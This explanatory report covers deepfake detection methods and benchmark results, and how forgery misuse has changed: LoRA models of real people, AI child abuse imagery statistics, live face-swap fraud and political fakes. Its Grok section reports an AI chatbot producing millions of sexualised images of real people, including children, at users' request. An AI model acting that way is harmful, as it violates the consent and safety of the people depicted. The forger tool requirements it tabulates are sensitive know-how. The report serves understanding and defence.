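A 3D face model reduces each frame to 53 numbers, 50 for expression and three for the jaw. A diffusion model then learns to generate sequences of these numbers from speech. It trains on 445 hours of real video and no fakes. To capture one person's habits, the method freezes the diffusion model's weights and trains a small add-on of about 528,000 parameters, which takes up to 15 minutes with eight reference videos.

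To test a video, the program adds noise to the measured movements and asks the model to estimate that noise, once with the personal add-on $c$ and once without it. With $z_t$ for the noisy movements and $a$ for the audio, the score is

$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, a, c)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, a)\|^2}$$

If the video is genuine, knowing the person's habits should reduce the error and make the score lower.

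Dividing the error with the add-on by the error without it matters because some speech is harder to predict. Suppose a lively genuine clip has an error of 0.45 with the add-on and 0.50 without it, while a calm fake has errors of 0.21 and 0.20. Judged only by the error with the add-on, the genuine clip looks more suspicious. The ratios are 0.90 for the genuine clip and 1.05 for the fake, which correctly makes the fake look more suspicious.

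Because the score ignores pixels, it should matter little whether a GAN or a diffusion model generated the video. A swapped face and an animated photograph may both move differently from the person they show. On four older video collections, the method achieved an average AUROC of 95.2%, compared with 91.0% for the best competing detector.

The researchers also ran a small test using 36 real clips and 36 fakes made with Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator. The clips showed three people who had allowed others to generate videos of them. ExposeAnyone's AUROC was 94.4%. Liu Xia (2026), in *面部动作分析识别深度伪造准确率超95%*, a Chinese newspaper report, says the system correctly identified nearly 95% of the fakes, but an AUROC is not a detection rate. On KoDF, a collection of videos of Korean speakers, the AUROC was 95.3%, but accuracy was between 86% and 91% when the researchers set thresholds.

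The system's main limit is that it needs genuine footage of the person. A politician has plenty, but a private individual may not, and the system can't work for an invented person. It also depends on measuring the face accurately. When it estimated a separate face shape for every frame, its AUROC on one dataset fell from 93.5% to 46.8%.

Shiohara and colleagues also saw slightly unstable scores when people were not speaking, and every real clip in their Sora test showed someone talking. Other kinds of detector have a similar weakness. In *When Stillness Looks Fake*, Cascone, Cascone and colleagues (2026) ran 16 published detectors on genuine conversations and compared silent and speaking moments of the same person. On YouTube conversations, all 16 tended to rate the silent moments as more fake.

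The effect was weaker in SBI and the three versions of GenD, which judge one frame at a time. A silent moment scored higher than a speaking one in 63% to 66% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no effect. For RealForensics, which follows the mouth over time, it was 86%. Cascone and colleagues suggest that detectors learned this bias from FaceForensics++, because several of its forgery methods reduce mouth movement. In a video call, a detector with this bias could flag a genuine participant who is only listening.

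### Cross-generator performance, compression and cost

Shiohara and colleagues ran at least one detector from most of these approaches on their Sora 2 clips, but did not include Attention-guided Noise Learning or GenD. OpenAI described the original Sora as a diffusion model, but the table is best read as a test on an unfamiliar video generator.

| Detector | Approach | Average AUROC | Range across the three people |
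|---|---|---|---|
| DIRE | Rebuilding with a diffusion model | 37.0% | 11.1–56.3% |
| SBI | Self-blended images | 47.2% | 45.1–50.7% |
| AEROBLADE | Rebuilding with an autoencoder | 62.5% | 43.8–91.7% |
| Effort | Adapted pretrained model | 67.8% | 56.9–85.4% |
| B-Free | Matched real and fake training images | 71.3% | 66.0–76.4% |
| ID-Reveal | Facial movement, with reference videos | 81.0% | 75.7–87.5% |
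| ExposeAnyone | Facial movement, with reference videos | 94.4% | 84.7–100% |

SBI's score fits the expectation that seam detection fails when there is no seam. AEROBLADE did well on only one of the three people, perhaps because it had no matching decoder and video compression had altered the frames. The two best methods were the only ones given genuine videos of each person.

The test is too small to rank the methods conclusively. Each person has only 12 real clips, cut from four videos, and clips from the same video share lighting and mood. ID-Reveal, a method from 2021, beat ExposeAnyone on one of the three people.

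Compression should damage facial movement less than pixel traces. Severe video compression lowered ExposeAnyone's AUROC by 2.0 percentage points and AltFreezing's by 36.7, although AltFreezing had scored slightly higher on the uncompressed clips. Among the image detectors, AEROBLADE withstood JPEG compression, blurring, cropping and noise better than Ojha and colleagues' detector in most settings. Corvi and colleagues' detector was even more robust, probably because its training data included damaged images.

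ExposeAnyone resists compression but requires a lot of computation. On an A100 it takes about 46 seconds to check an eight-second clip, half to measure the face and half to run the diffusion model, while SBI takes 0.8 seconds. A newsroom could wait 46 seconds to check a video of a head of state, but a social network could not wait that long for every upload, and the method is too slow for a live call. DIRE takes two seconds per image, which would also add up quickly if an operator checked every frame.

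A forger who knows which detector an operator uses can alter a fake to lower its detection score, so a detector that performs well on ordinary fakes may still miss ones altered this way.

### Provenance marks

A record of a file's origin can sometimes show whether an image is synthetic when analysis of its pixels can't. Content Credentials, an industry standard, attach a signed history to a file that names the camera or program that made it and lists later edits. An invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a signal hidden in the image itself during generation.

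A valid mark can identify a picture's source even if no detector recognises the generator, but a missing one proves little, because websites often remove attached records and people who run open models can switch watermarking off. Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer suggest that a company could also publish its autoencoder and keep the more valuable diffusion model private. Anyone could then check a suspect picture against the decoder, and the generator would not need to change.

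## How misuse has changed, and where GAN-based tools remain in use

Few forgers care which family of model they use, as long as it gives a convincing result with the photographs, equipment and skill they have. Diffusion models have made the most difference to forged still pictures of a real person in an invented scene, and much less to forged live video calls.

### What a forger needs

The table compares typical requirements for five kinds of tool.

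| Tool | Pictures of the victim | Preparation | Equipment | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder face swapper, from 2017 | Hundreds or thousands | Often days of training | Computer with a good graphics card | The victim's face in existing footage |
| DeepNude, a GAN-based program, 2019 | One | None | Home computer | A fake nude version of the photograph |
| InSwapper, usually classed as a GAN | One | None | Home computer | The victim's face in existing or live footage |
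| LoRA file for Stable Diffusion or Flux | About 20 | As little as 15 minutes of training | Graphics card with 24 GB of memory | Any number of new still pictures |
| Hosted editor such as Grok | One | None | Phone | An altered photograph |

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) takes the LoRA figures from model descriptions and online tutorials. The figures are close to a best case, since some of the most popular files were trained on about 200 pictures, and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory is high-end. But a forger who downloads someone else's finished file needs no pictures of the victim.

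Some forgery tools needed only one photograph even before diffusion models were used for forgery. One was DeepNude, whose creator told the news site Motherboard in 2019 that it used pix2pix, a GAN that turns one kind of picture into another. He withdrew the program within days, but copies kept circulating. One-pass face swappers, which predate diffusion swappers, also needed just one photograph.

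Diffusion models expanded what a forged image can show. To put a politician in a prison cell with a face-swapping tool, a forger first needs footage of someone else in a cell. A text-to-image model that has learned the politician's face can generate the cell, the clothes and the guards from a one-sentence prompt.

Comparing Stable Diffusion with two earlier systems helps separate the effect of diffusion from the effect of open weights, which are trained parameters that anyone can download and run. StyleGAN's weights were public from 2019, but its face model could produce only portraits. DALL·E 2, a diffusion model from 2022, could draw almost any scene, but it ran on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI at first barred users from uploading realistic faces. Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, had a similar range and public weights, so its users could turn off the safety filter and fine-tune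 the model on images of anyone.

Customised models that depict identifiable people are also more common on some hosting sites than on others. Hawkins and colleagues labelled 15,349 customised versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux on two sharing sites. On Civitai, which specialises in image generators, 11% of the Stable Diffusion versions and 35% of the Flux versions were designed to depict an identifiable person. On Hugging Face, a general repository for AI models, the shares were 0.3% and 14.5%. The base models were the same, so the sites' rules and users probably explain much of the gap. The comparison is imperfect because the Civitai sample contained only LoRA files.

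Text prompts removed most of the remaining skill. They don't depend on diffusion either, as autoregressive generators also accept them.

### Downloadable models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues also counted every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai up to December 2024. They found 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Four in five had a LoRA tag. Among the 2,083 deepfake models that the researchers labelled by hand across both sites, 96% depicted women.

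The label "celebrity" was used loosely. More than 1,000 of the models had tags referring to Instagram, and one of these depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. A small group of people made many of the models. Of the 2,804 uploaders, one posted 975 models, while about half posted only one.

The number of new models jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. That month, 44.3% of the new Flux LoRA files on Civitai depicted a real person. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to cheap fine-tuning and say Flux produces better pictures. The timing is consistent with Flux contributing to the rise, but the study has no comparison to separate its effect from the site's growth.

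These figures measure the supply of tools rather than abuse, since one download might produce thousands of pictures or none. The evidence about purpose is also indirect, because the researchers generated no images and relied on names, tags and descriptions. About 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", but only 77 were tagged "nude". Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to leave such tags out.

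In May 2025 Civitai announced that it would remove all models of identifiable people. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), the removal would cover all the models in the study. Removing a model stops new downloads from the site, but copies people have already saved still work.

### Child sexual abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material online, has recorded a change in the kind of video offenders make. In July 2024, most of the AI videos it had seen placed a child's face on existing footage, and only a handful were entirely synthetic (IWF, *AI advances could lead to more child sexual abuse videos, watchdog warns*, 2024). Offenders appeared to have made many of the face swaps with free, open-source software (IWF, *AI-generated videos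 of child sexual abuse a 'stark vision of the future'*).

The number of AI videos then rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that realistic full-motion video is commonplace and that single applications now do work that once took several tools. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives IWF counts for still images of 4,512 in all of 2025 and 6,310 in the first half of 2026.

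None of these counts shows which generators were used. The IWF warns about LoRA files, which suggests that customised open models are part of the problem. But LoRA can fine-tune many kinds of network, so the warning does not show how many of the images came from diffusion models.

AI material is still a small part of what the IWF handles. It received 491 reports containing realistic AI material in 2025, up from 193 in 2024, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) gives the total number of confirmed reports as 312,030, up from 291,730. AI reports made up about 0.16% of the total and 1.5% of the increase. Both shares could be too low, because IWF analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only when they already know the victim it depicts.

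A British helpline received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from under-18s who believed sexual images of them were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). That category covers ordinary image editing as well as AI.

### Grok on X

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI with an account on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress people in photographs, and the account posted the results publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

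*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Two teams estimated how many were sexualised.

| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images analysed | 525,000 | Random sample of 20,000 |
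| People counted | Women | Men, women and children |
| Share sexualised | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | About 3 million |

The second estimate is higher partly because it covers more people and a slightly longer period, and because it counts any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group found 12,995 sexualised images in the sample and scaled this up to about 4.6 million. In a third analysis, the research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from around the new year. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, Computer Weekly reported.

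All three studies classified pictures by what they showed. They did not establish how many of the people depicted were real or had refused consent, so the totals are not exact counts of victims.

The estimate for children is much less precise. The Center for Countering Digital Hate identified 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to about 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, treats this central estimate as a minimum, writing that Grok made "at least" 23,000 such images.

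The design of the generator behind the Grok images of early 2026 is uncertain. Grok used Flux from August to December 2024, when xAI introduced its own model, Aurora. xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) describes Aurora as an autoregressive network that can edit pictures users upload. xAI later released a newer generator, Grok Imagine, but didn't give its architecture in the announcement. No public record establishes which model made the 2026 images, so the largest known burst of sexualised deepfakes can't count as evidence about diffusion.

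The Grok case is better evidence about the effect of access. On 8 January X limited image creation by the Grok account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. A week later X said it would block requests for real people in revealing clothing, but Grok's own app and website still allowed users to make sexual images in private. In June 2026 Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

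Vergnolle, in an opinion article, blames missing safeguards. X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports under EU law, and in one it classed the spread of child abuse images as low risk. The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has not reached a conclusion either. Ofcom narrowed its case in October to X's duties on illegal content, according to its page *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). An EU ban on using AI to make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

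### Live impersonation and identity checks

Police have described several frauds that used fake faces on video, but they rarely name the software.

In June 2022 the FBI warned that people were using deepfakes and stolen personal data to apply for remote jobs. In some interviews the applicant's lip movements did not match the audio. The warning came two months before Stable Diffusion's public release, so the applicants were very unlikely to have used live face-swapping tools based on diffusion models.

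In 2023, Hong Kong police described a fraud in which suspects used eight stolen identity cards to make 90 loan applications and register 54 bank accounts. The suspects used deepfakes at least 20 times to get past facial recognition. In October 2024, the police announced 27 arrests over a romance scam in which deepfake video calls helped take about $46 million from victims.

The best-known deepfake video call may have been prerecorded. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video meeting with people who appeared to be the company's finance chief and several colleagues. Police believed the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public recordings. The employee barely interacted with the others, so a generator too slow for live video could have made it.

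One-pass swappers such as InSwapper are better suited to calls in which the victim can ask questions, because even StreamingSwap, a flow-matching swapper built for live video, would respond more than a second late. The free programs commonly used for live face swaps also run older types of model. DeepFaceLive uses autoencoders trained on one person and can also swap from a single photograph. Deep-Live-Cam, which became popular in August 2024, uses InSwapper and can sharpen its small output with GFPGAN, a face-restoration network built around StyleGAN2.

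Fraudsters can use face-swapping tools without understanding the technology behind them. Wired reported in April 2024 on West African romance scammers who ran a face-swapping app on one phone and pointed a second phone's camera at the first phone's screen during the call. The app's design is unknown.

Companies that sell identity checks provide more detail about tools. iProov named SwapFace, DeepFaceLive and Swapstream as the most common face-swap programs in the attacks it saw in 2023, and said that such attacks rose by 704% between the first and second halves of the year. The list is a useful lead, but the rise is hard to judge without knowing how many attacks there were, and iProov benefits when customers worry about face-swaps.

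The claim that live fraud still relies on GAN-type or autoencoder swappers is therefore an inference from dates, speed and the software in circulation. The inference is strong for cases before 2026, although no police account of the Hong Kong frauds identifies the program used. It will weaken as diffusion systems get faster.

### Fake profile pictures

StyleGAN gave the operators of fake accounts newly generated faces, which have no earlier copies for a reverse image search to find. If an account uses a stolen photograph, such a search can lead an investigator to the photograph's real owner. From February 2019, visitors to the website This Person Does Not Exist could get a new StyleGAN portrait by reloading the page, for free and without any technical skill.

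Influence campaigns adopted the portraits quickly. In December 2019 Facebook removed a network of several hundred accounts, many of which used generated faces. In December 2022 its parent company, Meta, reported that more than two-thirds of the deceptive networks it had disrupted that year included accounts whose profile pictures were probably GAN-made.

That figure counts networks in which at least some accounts have such pictures. The share of all accounts is far smaller. In 2024 Kai-Cheng Yang, Danishjeet Singh and Filippo Menczer searched Twitter for GAN faces by looking for StyleGAN's fixed eye position. They estimated that 0.021% to 0.044% of active accounts had such faces, or about 10,000 accounts on a given day. Many of these accounts spread scams and spam or amplified coordinated messages.

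A forger using StyleGAN gets a single headshot, with no easy way to show the same invented person at work, on holiday or with friends. A text-to-image model with a reference picture or a LoRA file can produce these scenes, and a video model can make the person speak. The extra images and video matter more for a romance scam or a fake journalist than for an account that only reposts slogans, which needs one small picture.

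Nobody has reliably measured how far operators have switched from GANs to diffusion models. Searches based on eye position miss most diffusion portraits, so a fall in the number of accounts found this way could mean that operators are using fewer fake faces or that they are generating them with diffusion models instead.

### Political deception

Two political fakes show the difference in output. In March 2022 hackers put a video on a Ukrainian news site in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. The head matched the body poorly and barely moved, and viewers quickly recognised the fake. A year later Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, typed prompts into Midjourney and published dozens of pictures of Donald Trump being arrested. Hawkins and colleagues list Midjourney among the systems that adopted diffusion. The pictures showed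 police, streets and a struggle that had never been filmed. Higgins said he had made them with AI, but other users shared them without his explanation.

Whole-scene video has since made such fabrications more elaborate. In October 2025, days before the Irish presidential election, a fake television bulletin announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. It imitated the national broadcaster's presenters and Connolly, who went on to win. It is not known which generator was used to make the video.

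Some deepfakes use only a voice. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a cloned voice resembling Joe Biden's told them not to vote in the primary.

### How large is the change?

People who see a change in kind can point to the victims and to how little effort the images now take. The forum Mr. Deepfakes hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to research that Conger and colleagues cite. That total is not directly comparable with Grok's, which includes still pictures of people in swimwear. But making the forum's videos took suitable footage, time and some skill, and the usual targets were famous. Grok's users needed one picture and a sentence, and the people they targeted included ordinary X users.

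The Grok figures also suggest that easy tools create new abuse rather than merely replacing older methods. Output rose fourteenfold in nine days and fell once X restricted access, which would not be expected if the same people would have made the images anyway. Some requests came from curiosity about a trend, and some users may have moved to other tools afterwards, but the surge is hard to explain without a large number of people who would not have installed a face swapper.

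The first argument on the opposing side is that many harms require little sophisticated forgery. In business email compromise, a fraudster typically poses as a manager or supplier by email. The FBI recorded about $2.8 billion in losses from this fraud in 2024, roughly a hundred times the Arup loss. The FBI does not separate out cases that involved deepfakes, but the fraud was already a multibillion-dollar problem before video calls could be convincingly faked.

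Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 deepfakes from the 2024 elections and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. They argued that someone could have made content similar to the deceptive ones cheaply without AI, for instance by editing a real clip or giving it a false caption. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. Both findings predate the video models of 2025 and 2026, and Meta's figure leaves out any fakes that went unnoticed.

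There is less disagreement when each type of abuse is considered separately. The evidence of a change in kind is strong for sexual images, although the GAN-based DeepNude could already make fake nudes from one photograph in 2019, and the Grok case may not involve diffusion. Older face swappers are still the more likely tools for live fraud. In politics, newer generators let forgers depict more, but few effects on voters have been measured. Police could improve the evidence by reporting which programs they find on computers seized from fraudsters.
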